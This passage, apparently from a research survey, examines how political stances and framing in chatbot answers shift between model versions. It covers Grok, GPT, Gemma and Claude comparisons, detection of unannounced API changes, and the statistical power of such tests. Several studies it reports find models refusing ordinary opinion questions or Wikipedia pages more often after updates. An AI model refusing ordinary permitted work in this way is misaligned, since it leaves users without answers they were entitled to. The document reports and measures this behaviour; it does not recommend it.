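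Refusals can change even more abruptly. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, and compared the results with those David Rozado published in 2024. The researchers copied Rozado's prompts and, when a chatbot declined to answer, told it up to five more times to pick an option. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, and when it did answer, it sometimes added that its choice was arbitrary.

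Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right, and only on one of the two quizzes. The other, Pew's, classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings also cites a *New York Times* test in which Grok's answers to more than half the questions moved right between its May and July 2025 versions.

Brookings asked each question three times and kept the most frequent answer, which is too few repeats to detect small changes. If a chatbot agrees with a statement 60% of the time and disagrees otherwise, the majority of three answers will be "agree" 65% of the time. Two tests of an unchanged chatbot would then record different answers to that statement 46% of the time. The finding that most chatbots had not moved to the right therefore rules out a large, general shift but not a modest one.

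OpenAI's comparison is the only one of these in which a developer tested its own releases. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than GPT-4o and o3, a drop of only 0.03 from a score of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI reports improvement on all five axes and says the newer models also held up better on emotionally charged prompts. However, OpenAI built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them, and the grader was one of the GPT-5 models. The lower score is good evidence that GPT-5 came closer to OpenAI's own definition of objectivity, but weaker evidence that a reader from either party would find the answers fairer.

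These studies also handle refusals differently, which can lead to opposite results. Suppose an old version always takes a position that scores 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the new version refuses half the time and otherwise takes the same position. A study that leaves out refusals will report no change, while one that scores them at the midpoint of 5 will report a move from 7 to 6, towards the centre. On OpenAI's test, the new version could look more biased, because the test counts a refusal without a valid reason as a form of bias.

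### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows how much the midpoint method can hide. It compares Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, using the same five types of scripted user, whose views on abortion range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each user sends seven messages, some of which reveal their view, then asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. Each release had 50 conversations with each type of user and gave three answers per conversation, for a total of 750.

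The judge model, GPT-5.5, first classified each answer by whether it took a position. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. If the answer took a position, the judge scored it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The table shows the share of answers that took a position and their average score, with the number of such answers in brackets.

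| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 (34) | 29% | 4.41 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 (44) | 15% | 5.05 (22) |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 (20) | 33% | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 (2) | 16% | 0.83 (24) |

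Grok 3 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and told moderately conservative users nearly the opposite. Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users an answer slightly more restrictive than the midpoint, but its answer to strongly conservative users still presumably matched their views.

If refusals count as 5, almost none of this is visible. Let $a$ be the share of answers that take a position and $m$ the average score of those answers. The overall average is then

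$$\bar{s} = 5 + a(m - 5)$$

Grok 3 took a position in 100 of its 750 answers, with an average of 5.74, so its overall average is $5 + 0.133 \times 0.74 = 5.10$. Grok 4.3 took a position in 150, with an average of 3.58, so its overall average is $5 + 0.20 \times (-1.42) = 4.72$. The average fell by more than two points among answers that took a position but by less than 0.4 overall, because at least four in five of each model's answers were refusals, which count as 5 in the overall average.

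The same method gives similar scores to assistants that behave differently. In the July tests, Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion in all 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Both assistants' scores average close to 5, but only Claude's answers varied with the user's politics.

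Leaving refusals out is better but can also mislead, because the two releases took positions with different mixes of users. Grok 3 took a position in 26% of its answers to liberals and 7% of its answers to conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so in 22% and 25%. If Grok 4.3 had kept its average for each type of user but taken positions with the same mix of users as Grok 3, its overall average would have been about 4.5 instead of 3.6. So roughly 60% of the fall comes from giving the same types of user different answers, and the rest comes from taking positions with more conservatives.

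Timoneda concludes that the newer release leans significantly more conservative. That is right overall, but moderately liberal users got the same average from both releases, and moderately conservative users got answers closer to the middle from Grok 4.3. The claim that Grok stopped accommodating liberals therefore depends on the strongly liberal users, for whom the average score fell by 4.8 points. That fall is too large to be chance, because it would be more than three standard errors even if the scores were as spread out as the scale allows and every answer within a conversation agreed.

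How often the models took a position also depended heavily on the user pressing for an answer. Without pressing, Grok 3 took a position in only 3 of 250 conversations and Grok 4.3 in 33. Of Grok 3's 100 positions, 84 came after the user pressed a second time. Asking only once would have shown that Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer, but would have left only three Grok 3 positions to compare with its answers.

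One weakness of the comparison is that only one judge scored both releases, whereas the main July study used both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and dropped answers they classified differently. On Grok 4.3's answers, using both judges changes the average from 4.4 to about 4 for strongly liberal users and from 0.8 to about 0 for strongly conservative users. Differences of that size could not produce the change between releases among strongly liberal users, but they would matter if the change were smaller.

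Timoneda also registered the plan for the July study before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. The February conversations came from an earlier archive and had no registered plan. They include no users without a stated view, so Grok 3's default answer can't be compared with Grok 4.3's. The comparison also covers only one issue and skips the releases in between, such as Grok 4, so the change could have happened in any of them.

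### When the old model is gone

Nobody can now fix these gaps by running more conversations with Grok 3, because xAI no longer makes it available. Timoneda could compare the releases only because the February answers had been saved. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers can't find out later what a model would have answered to a question nobody asked at the time. They want independent researchers to ask the same questions every day or week and store the answers.

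Saved answers can be scored again with a better judge or a new codebook, but they only cover the prompts that were run at the time. If a researcher suspects in 2027 that Grok's framing of nuclear power changed in early 2026, an archive of conversations about abortion will not help. Broad prompt panels are therefore worth running even on issues where nobody expects a shift.

Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because anyone with a copy can keep running the old version. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. When the prompt included a short biography stating the user's ideology, the gap between the stances given to liberals and conservatives grew from 1.11 points in Gemma 2 to 1.47 in Gemma 3. Other changes to the prompt showed no uniform increase. Gemma 3 was thus more sensitive to the user's stated politics,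 but not to political wording in general.

Although the researchers had both models, they could not tell which part of training had caused the change, because Google had changed several parts at once. They suggest comparing successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

### How training shifts a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They studied the two stages that usually turn a raw language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, the developer uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to train the model to answer more like the better one.

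At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions on 11 topics five times each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92 of 100 answers they checked. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift between two checkpoints is

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

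Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the model's stances. When researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That share was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the share supporting immigration rose by 15.

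Neither Alpaca nor WildChat was made to teach a view on immigration. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and Bhatia and colleagues think the new models learned to do the same. So a developer who switched from Alpaca to WildChat to make an assistant sound more natural could unintentionally make it more neutral about immigration.

Preference optimisation usually had a smaller effect. With UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, the share of supportive answers about abortion rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the training algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the better and worse answers in such datasets tend to express very similar values, so training on them does little to change the values the model expresses. But one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points, which users of a released assistant could well notice.

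When the researchers built preference data in which the two answers did express different values, this stage could also reshape the model's stances. Developers could therefore cause a shift by accident at this stage too. For example, if human raters prefer answers with more statistics, and those answers favour one side of an issue, the model may learn the political lean along with the statistics. The raters' instructions might not mention politics, so a developer would have to check the stances in the data to notice.

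These experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and fairly simple training, so the percentages won't carry over to current assistants. They do show that a model's stance can shift without any political intention. They help less in explaining Grok, because the researchers did not vary the user's politics, and the striking change in Grok 4.3 depended on the user's politics. It stopped accommodating strongly liberal users but continued to accommodate conservatives. xAI's public statements fit a deliberate move to the right, but Timoneda points out that Grok's answers alone can't show whether the company intended it.

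### Mostly stance, seldom frames

None of these comparisons labelled the leading frame of each answer. The Political Compass studies could not have done so, because the models picked from four options, such as "agree", and wrote no text whose frame could be labelled. *Changing Tunes* collected written answers but reported their political direction and hedging. OpenAI's axis for asymmetric coverage comes nearest, but it covers only the balance between sides.

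Like other stance measures, the Grok scores would not change if the arguments in a new release's answers shifted from bodily autonomy to limits on state power. Grok 4.3's answers might also discuss abortion in the same terms as Grok 3's and differ only in their conclusions.

The refusals may be the best place to look for frames. Across the two releases, 1,250 of the 1,500 answers took no position, so the stance scores exclude them. Some only state that the model has no opinion, but an answer that sets out both sides still has to put one consideration first and give some more room than others. Timoneda plans to publish the transcripts, so with a codebook made for assistants' answers, researchers could measure whether the framing changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 even though Grok 3 is gone. Other archives could be reused in the same way. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language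 Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), for instance, suggests using its collection of answers for research on framing effects.

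## Can a change be detected when the provider announces none?

Outsiders can often detect an unannounced change to a service, but the answers alone rarely show what changed. Serious changes can still go unnoticed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

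A named release gives researchers a date to test. For a silent change they have to find the date as well, so they put the same prompt panel to a service every day or every week and look for answers that start to differ and stay different. They also have to separate a change to the system from three other causes of different answers:

- Sampling noise: the same prompt can get different answers a minute apart. Two runs close together show how much this contributes.
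- Prompt order: if one prompt lists many items, rearranging them can change the answers. Keeping the order fixed removes this effect, and changing it between two runs on the same day measures it.
- News: an assistant with web search can find new articles. Researchers can compare it with the same model without search, or ask questions whose answers don't depend on recent events.

### Twelve models before the 2024 election

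Sarah Cen and colleagues used this design in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they put 573 questions to 12 models, most of them almost every day. Each question came in 22 variations, such as one that began with "I am a Democrat". The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the method is more useful than the results.

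Of the twelve models, eight had no internet access, three were "online" versions of those models to which the researchers had added a search tool, and one was a Perplexity model with built-in search. The questions included 158 meant to be insensitive to time, such as one about the debate over healthcare before 2024, and 415 that were time-sensitive, such as which candidate voters trust more on the economy. Another 32 questions, about mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, had nothing to do with the election, so a change in those answers would suggest that the whole system had changed, not just its handling of politics.

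To compare thousands of differently worded answers, the researchers turned each one into an embedding of 384 numbers, which works like the word embeddings in FrameAxis but represents a whole answer. For each model and question, they averaged the embeddings over the whole study to get $\bar{u}$. Then they calculated how far each day's embedding $u_t$ was from that average:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert u_t \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u} \rVert}$$

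This cosine distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaging it over a group of questions gives one number per day, and a lasting change in the service should appear as a step in that series.

Measuring from the overall average can miss a change, though. Suppose the old and new answers are a distance of 0.1 apart and otherwise never vary. If the change comes 64% of the way through the study, the average lies closer to the old answers, so the series jumps from 0.013 to 0.042. If the change comes exactly halfway, the average is equally far from both, so the series stays at 0.025. Measuring from the first few weeks' answers would avoid this problem.

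### Steps with and without a known cause

The GPT-4o series has a step on 2 October, when the model name the researchers were using switched from OpenAI's May version to its August version. This is a useful check on the method, because it detected a change that really happened.

Steps on 3 and 24 September have no known cause. The first appears in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it is prominent in questions about predictions and exit polls but not in those about the election process. A change in the study's own software seems at least as likely to have caused it as a change in the models. Two competitors are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, and the researchers had asked for fixed, dated versions of at least two of the Claude models. The study's Perplexity model also changed on 3 September, so someone was probably editing the software around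 then.

GPT-4o with search shows another step around 11 October, for both types of question, which may have come from truncated answers. Cen and colleagues cut off every answer after 128 tokens to save money, and more answers broke off early around that time. The cutoff can also hide changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search shows none of the steps seen in the version without search, probably because many of its answers reached the limit while still restating the question, which made them look alike.

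The two types of question separated the effects of news from those of system changes less cleanly than planned. Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search changed its answers to time-sensitive questions but not to the others. It had no access to the news, so the time-sensitive questions must have been better at revealing whatever had changed. A shift confined to those questions is therefore evidence of an effect from news only if the model can search.

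The noise can look like a shift in framing. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.0 Pro about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, one answer covered his poll ratings and the investigation of his son. A later answer covered classified documents, his age and inflation, even though the model had no search tool and the researchers had set it to pick the most probable word every time. Comparing only those two answers could easily suggest that the framing had shifted, but the full series for this model shows constant fluctuation rather than a step.

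Cen and colleagues could not explain this variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely cause. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests can also go to different hardware.

### Five chatbots over 30 days

Most people use a chat interface, where the provider chooses the model version, system prompt and tools. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Oleg Vasilyev followed five chatbot configurations (Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings) through their ordinary interfaces from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms,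 from 1 to 5, and added a confidence rating and a short comment. Two runs a day, each in a fresh temporary chat, produced 16,500 judgments.

To measure drift over a given number of days, Vasilyev took every pair of days that far apart. For each item, he compared each score from the earlier day with each score from the later day, then averaged all the absolute differences. For a gap of zero days, he compared only the two runs from the same day.

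Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the order of the items, which was the same for both runs on a given day but changed overnight, since one more day of news can hardly change the judgment of a law from 2010. Over the next 24 days, drift added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. Reordering the items may therefore have affected the results as much as several weeks of drift. The design can't fully separate the effect of the new order from that of the extra day, but a third daily run in a different order would have done so.

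Against this background, three changes in the services stood out.

| Service | When | What a user could notice | What changed in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | A later knowledge cutoff, but only if the user asked for it | Comments were 16% longer, and reforms got lower scores for effect and contestedness |
| Mistral | From 27 September | A renamed option, and a day later a missing one | Comments on actions grew from about 31 to 90 characters, confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and scores became milder |
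| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Nothing | Zero scores for actions rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, and confidence fell by about half a point |

Mistral partly announced its change in release notes that described a phased move to a new interface, but the interface's documentation doesn't name the model behind it. Anthropic published only one version of the Opus 5 system prompt, with no change during the experiment, so the cause of the Opus episode is unknown.

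### Permutation tests

Vasilyev checked these changes with permutation tests, which work like the shuffling described earlier but shuffle days instead of answers. Sonnet's comments averaged 82.5 characters on the six days when it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026, and 71.0 on the 23 days when it gave January. He left out one day on which it gave both. There are 475,020 ways to choose 6 of those 29 days. If the reported cutoff had nothing to do with the comments, many of the other choices should give a difference at least as large. The share that did, which is the p-value, was less than one in 10,000.

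It is right to shuffle whole days because a day's judgments are not independent. If the provider changes one setting, all 110 of a chatbot's judgments that day may move together. Shuffling them individually would count one odd day as 110 separate pieces of evidence.

The test also assumes that the days are interchangeable, which is doubtful if neighbouring days resemble each other. A slow drift could make any cluster of days look unusual. A stricter test would keep the pattern of the six days and slide it along the calendar, but with only 29 positions, its p-value could not fall below about 0.03. The brief reversal on 22 September, in the middle of the episode, is more convincing evidence. Sonnet's reported cutoff went back to January for that one day, and its comment length and contestedness scores also returned to their usual levels.

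The Opus episode had no such marker. Vasilyev found the five unusual days by looking at the scores, so testing them against the rest would have been circular. If a researcher picks the five highest-scoring of 30 days, no other five days can give a larger difference, so the p-value will be 1 in 142,506 even if the series is pure noise.

He therefore split the data by calendar date, comparing all nine days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September with the 21 days from that date onwards. This put four ordinary days in the first group, which weakened the contrast, but 11 of 12 quantities still differed at the usual 5% level. These results are weaker evidence than 11 separate confirmations, because the 12 quantities are six measures at each of two effort settings that moved together. The date isn't a fully independent choice either, since the episode visibly ended on it. Even so, chance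 is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

### Finding an unknown date

Often no release or renamed menu suggests where to split the series, but change-point detection can search for the date. With a complete series, a researcher can split it at every possible day, record the difference between the days before and after each split, and keep the largest. Repeating the search on shuffled days shows how large that maximum tends to get by chance. Comparing the observed maximum with the shuffled ones corrects for having tried every date, which testing the best-looking date alone would not do.

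Continuous monitoring needs a rule that works while answers are still coming in. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the alarm time as the first moment when a detection statistic rises above a threshold. A classic statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

Here $d_t$ is the day's distance from a set of baseline answers, and $k$ is halfway between the normal distance and the distance worth detecting. On normal days the sum stays near zero. Suppose the distance is normally 0.10 and rises to 0.13 after a change, and $k$ is 0.115. The sum then grows by 0.015 a day and passes a threshold of 0.06 on the fifth day. Doubling the threshold delays the alarm until the ninth day but makes false alarms rarer.

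### Is it still the same model?

Researchers can also test whether a service still runs the same model without asking it about politics. These tests mostly use an API, the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two batches of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they share the same character or token. If answers resemble others from their own batch more than those from the other batch, the two sources probably differ.

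With about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration to a model 77% of the time. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, because their answers did not match those from the weights Meta published. For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders have no trusted copy and must compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

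A provider could also try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers the case where a dishonest provider substitutes another model for only some requests. This is harder to detect because most answers still come from the advertised model.

Cheaper tests use much less text. The log-probability method from Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. It averages each token's log-probability over several requests, then uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. In experiments on small models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers reached through one large gateway provided the probabilities.

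The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where about six would be expected at the average rate. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The 37 therefore remain unconfirmed, although the threshold for suspecting a change was strict.

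The later method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the reply. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. A tiny change in the model will make one of them clearly more likely, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now produces only one. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of a provider, Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

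*Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a limit that all these tests share. They can show that a service's behavior has changed, but the output text can't prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. For example, a new graphics chip or a new political instruction could each produce a positive result.

### From a change in text to a change in framing

An embedding shift shows that the text has changed, but the framing may be the same. After the step in its embeddings on 3 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still declined to predict how men and women would vote, but its typical answer now opened with an apology. Most of the rest was nearly identical. Cen and colleagues found that small differences like this produced a clear step because they persisted across many questions.

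One of the changes around 24 September was closer to a change in framing. An earlier answer about Kamala Harris's popularity had mentioned a "net unfavorable rating", while the new one referred to the challenges she faced in public perception. The distance series does not distinguish between an added apology and a softened judgment.

Mistral's change in 2026 is a rough test of how separate the two can be. For each reform, the chatbots also had to name the dimension that decided the score (lives, income or institutions), which resembles a very coarse leading frame. Mistral departed from the usual choice in 9 of 420 judgments before its switch and 13 of 480 afterwards, or about 2% and 3%. Its comments roughly tripled in length and its confidence fell by a point, but its choice of dimension hardly changed. However, the reforms made that choice fairly obvious, and a finer set of frames might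 have revealed more.

These tests can also miss a real change in framing. The two rent control answers at the start share nearly all their sentences, so their embeddings would probably be close despite their different frames. A test that sends only the letter "x" could miss a filter or instruction that applies only to political questions. Researchers should therefore supplement general tests with a panel of contested issues, run on a fixed schedule.

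A sensible sequence would be:

1. Run a cheap test of the model every day and the issue panel every week or two, with repeated answers to each prompt, and save everything.
2. After an alarm from either, collect a new batch at once, including control prompts on uncontested subjects.
3. Mix the saved and new answers, hide their dates, and label the leading frames with one codebook.
4. Compare the frames prompt by prompt, and confirm any shift on answers that played no part in finding it.

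The test from Gao and colleagues could handle the comparison if researchers changed its measure of similarity. Suppose two answers to prompt $i$ count as similar only if they have the same leading frame. In the notation used earlier, the distance between versions A and B then becomes

$$\sum_f \left( p_A(f \mid i) - p_B(f \mid i) \right)^2$$

This ignores changes in wording that do not change the frames. Labelling some answers from weeks without an alarm is also worthwhile, because it shows how often the frames shift when the general tests detect nothing.

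In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) followed up an alarm in a similar way, though for refusals rather than frames. Every two weeks, their system asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's soon reached 30%. OpenAI had announced no change. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused the control page, "Skilled worker".

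It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 repeats, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. This suggests a new restriction but doesn't establish one, because all the repeats came after the alarm. A model that refuses a page three times in four will still answer a single check one time in four, so the earlier success doesn't show that the refusal rate had risen. To test for a rise, the researchers would have needed repeated answers from August, before they had any reason to be interested in that page.

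## How small a shift can be detected, and how small a shift matters?

Researchers' chance of detecting a shift in framing between versions depends mostly on how many prompts they use. With 500 prompts and five answers per prompt from each version, they can usually detect a change of three percentage points in how often a frame leads. If they looked only at the average, they would almost certainly miss a 20-point change on one topic in a hundred, but people asking about that topic would be much more likely to notice it.

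### The standard error of a paired comparison

Suppose a study tracks one frame, housing supply, using a panel of $n$ prompts that each version answers $k$ times. On prompt $i$, supply is the leading frame with true probability $p_{A,i}$ in the old version and $p_{B,i}$ in the new one, so the true change is $\delta_i = p_{B,i} - p_{A,i}$. The researchers want to estimate the average of $\delta_i over all the prompts of this kind that they might have used, and their estimate will be off for two reasons.

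The measured change on a prompt varies partly because a version gives different answers to the same prompt. If each answer leads with supply with probability $p$, the share of $k$ answers that do so has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$. Let $w$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over prompts and versions. Since both versions contribute, this adds about $2w/k$ to the variance of the measured change.

The other is that the true change differs between prompts. A new version might lead with supply much more often on rent control but no more often on zoning, so a different set of prompts would have given a different average. Let $t$ be the standard deviation of $\delta_i$ across prompts.

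These two sources of error are unrelated, so their variances add up. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the total by $n$, and the standard error is the square root:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{t^2 + 2w/k}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula in different notation for comparing models' test scores.

Suppose that supply leads in 30% of answers overall, but far more often on some prompts than on others, so that $w$ is 0.12. Suppose also that $t$ is 0.10, meaning that the change on a typical prompt is about 10 points away from the average change. With 500 prompts and five answers each,

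$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.048}{500}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a measured change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measurement to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable shift is therefore 2.80 standard errors, or about 3.0 points. With 100 prompts it is 6.7 points.

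Researchers can sometimes detect smaller shifts, but their estimates then tend to be too large. With this panel, they would detect a true increase of 1.5 points about 29% of the time. Only measured changes of at least 2.1 points count as significant, so whenever they detected the increase, they would overstate it by 40% or more.

Researchers can use a result that isn't significant to limit how large the shift could plausibly be. If the measured change is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 3 points, they can rule out a large average shift. Reporting the interval is more informative than reporting "no change".

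Using the same prompts for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. If each version had its own random set of 500 prompts, one set might happen to contain more prompts that nearly always produce a supply frame. With the numbers above, the smallest detectable shift would double to 6.0 points.

### Why repeats cannot replace prompts

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces $2w/k$ but does nothing about $t^2$. The table shows four ways of spending 2,500 answers per version.

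| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

Even an unlimited number of answers to 100 prompts would do no better than one answer each to 2,500 prompts.

The first few repeats are still worth having, because good prompts take time to write. With 500 prompts, going from one answer per prompt to five cuts the smallest detectable shift from 6.3 points to 3.0. Going from five to 24 cuts it to 1.8, and no number of repeats can bring it below 1.3.

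*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests such as mathematics and programming. The noise from varying answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers reduced the total noise a lot. On one set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repeats, but by only 2 to 4 points with both. These tests have right answers, so the relative sizes of the two kinds of noise could be different for frames. Researchers could estimate their own values of $w$ and $t$ from a small pilot with many repeats.

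If researchers care only about the prompts in their panel, $t$ drops out of the formula. They usually care about other prompts too, but the shuffling test described earlier covers only the panel, since it mixes the two versions' answers within each prompt. A significant result means that the versions frame these particular prompts differently, not that they would differ in the same way on others.

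The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. A panel of 50 issues with ten wordings each has 500 prompts, but a change on rent control will probably appear in all ten of its wordings. If the true change is the same for every wording of an issue, the smallest detectable shift is 4.8 points instead of 3.0. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage.

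Miller advises against reducing the noise in a model's answers by setting it to always pick its most probable word, because this can distort the results. Suppose the old version leads with supply in 55% of answers and the new one in 45%. With the randomness switched off, the old version might lead with supply every time and the new one never, turning a shift of 10 points into one of 100. A shift from 90% to 60% could disappear, because both versions might lead with supply every time.

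### A large shift on one topic

Suppose a new release changes its framing of one topic in 100, so that supply leads 20 percentage points more often on that topic. The average over all topics moves by only 0.2 points. With the same $w$ and $t$ as before, detecting that shift would take about 114,000 prompts, and the result wouldn't show which topic had changed. This matters especially for detecting manipulation, because someone who wanted to steer an assistant might target a single issue.

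Testing each topic separately is far more efficient. But 100 tests at the 5% level would flag about five topics even if nothing had changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic has to pass at the 0.05% level. The multiplier rises from 2.80 to 4.32, and the number of prompts needed per topic is

$$n = \frac{4.32^2 \times 0.058}{0.20^2} \approx 27.1$$

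or 28 after rounding up. For 100 topics, that makes 2,800 prompts and 14,000 answers per version. The true requirement is nearer 33 prompts per topic, because researchers have to estimate the spread of the changes from so few prompts. These figures also assume perfect labels, and labelling errors usually make a shift look smaller.

The panel of 500 prompts would have only five per topic. Even on optimistic assumptions, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 47 points or more on a single topic.

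The number of prompts needed rises quite slowly as researchers correct for more tests. Testing 15 frames on each of the 100 topics would mean 1,500 tests but would require only 37 prompts per topic instead of 28. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives a similar example. With 100 paired cases, correcting for 666 comparisons among 37 models raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

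The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. If ten of the 100 topics had really shifted by 20 points, about 20 prompts per topic would be enough. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply this method to all the comparisons in a study, which prevents researchers from correcting for only those they report.

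Researchers can also screen every topic first, then retest the ones they flag. With 16 prompts per topic and no correction, they would flag the changed topic 90% of the time, along with about five others by chance. Retesting those six topics with 23 new prompts each, and correcting for six tests, would again detect the real change 90% of the time. The overall chance of success is about the same, but this approach needs 8,700 answers per version instead of 14,000. The old version must still be running, because saved answers won't cover the new prompts.

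### What a large panel costs

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Developers can't switch off its reasoning, the text it generates before answering. Suppose a prompt takes 100 tokens, the reasoning 1,000 and the answer 500, with the reasoning charged as output. Each answer costs about 6 cents, and 14,000 answers cost about $850, or half that if researchers submit the prompts in batches and wait for the results.

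*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at 2 dollars for input and 10 dollars for output, so the same panel would cost about 210 dollars. Using Sol to judge both versions' answers would add about 170 dollars if each call included a 1,000-token codebook and produced 300 tokens of output.

Most research groups can therefore afford one comparison, but monitoring Astra every week with the full panel would cost about $44,000 a year. Using the 500-prompt panel instead would cost about $7,900 a year.

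For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Sarah Cen's team asked models questions almost daily for nearly four months. This cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, even though the team cut the answers short. Asking weekly would have avoided most of the cost, but the team would have known the date of each change less precisely.

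Human work may well cost more than generating the answers. If two coders each spend three minutes on each of 400 answers, the gold labels alone take 40 person-hours.

### How much does framing move readers?

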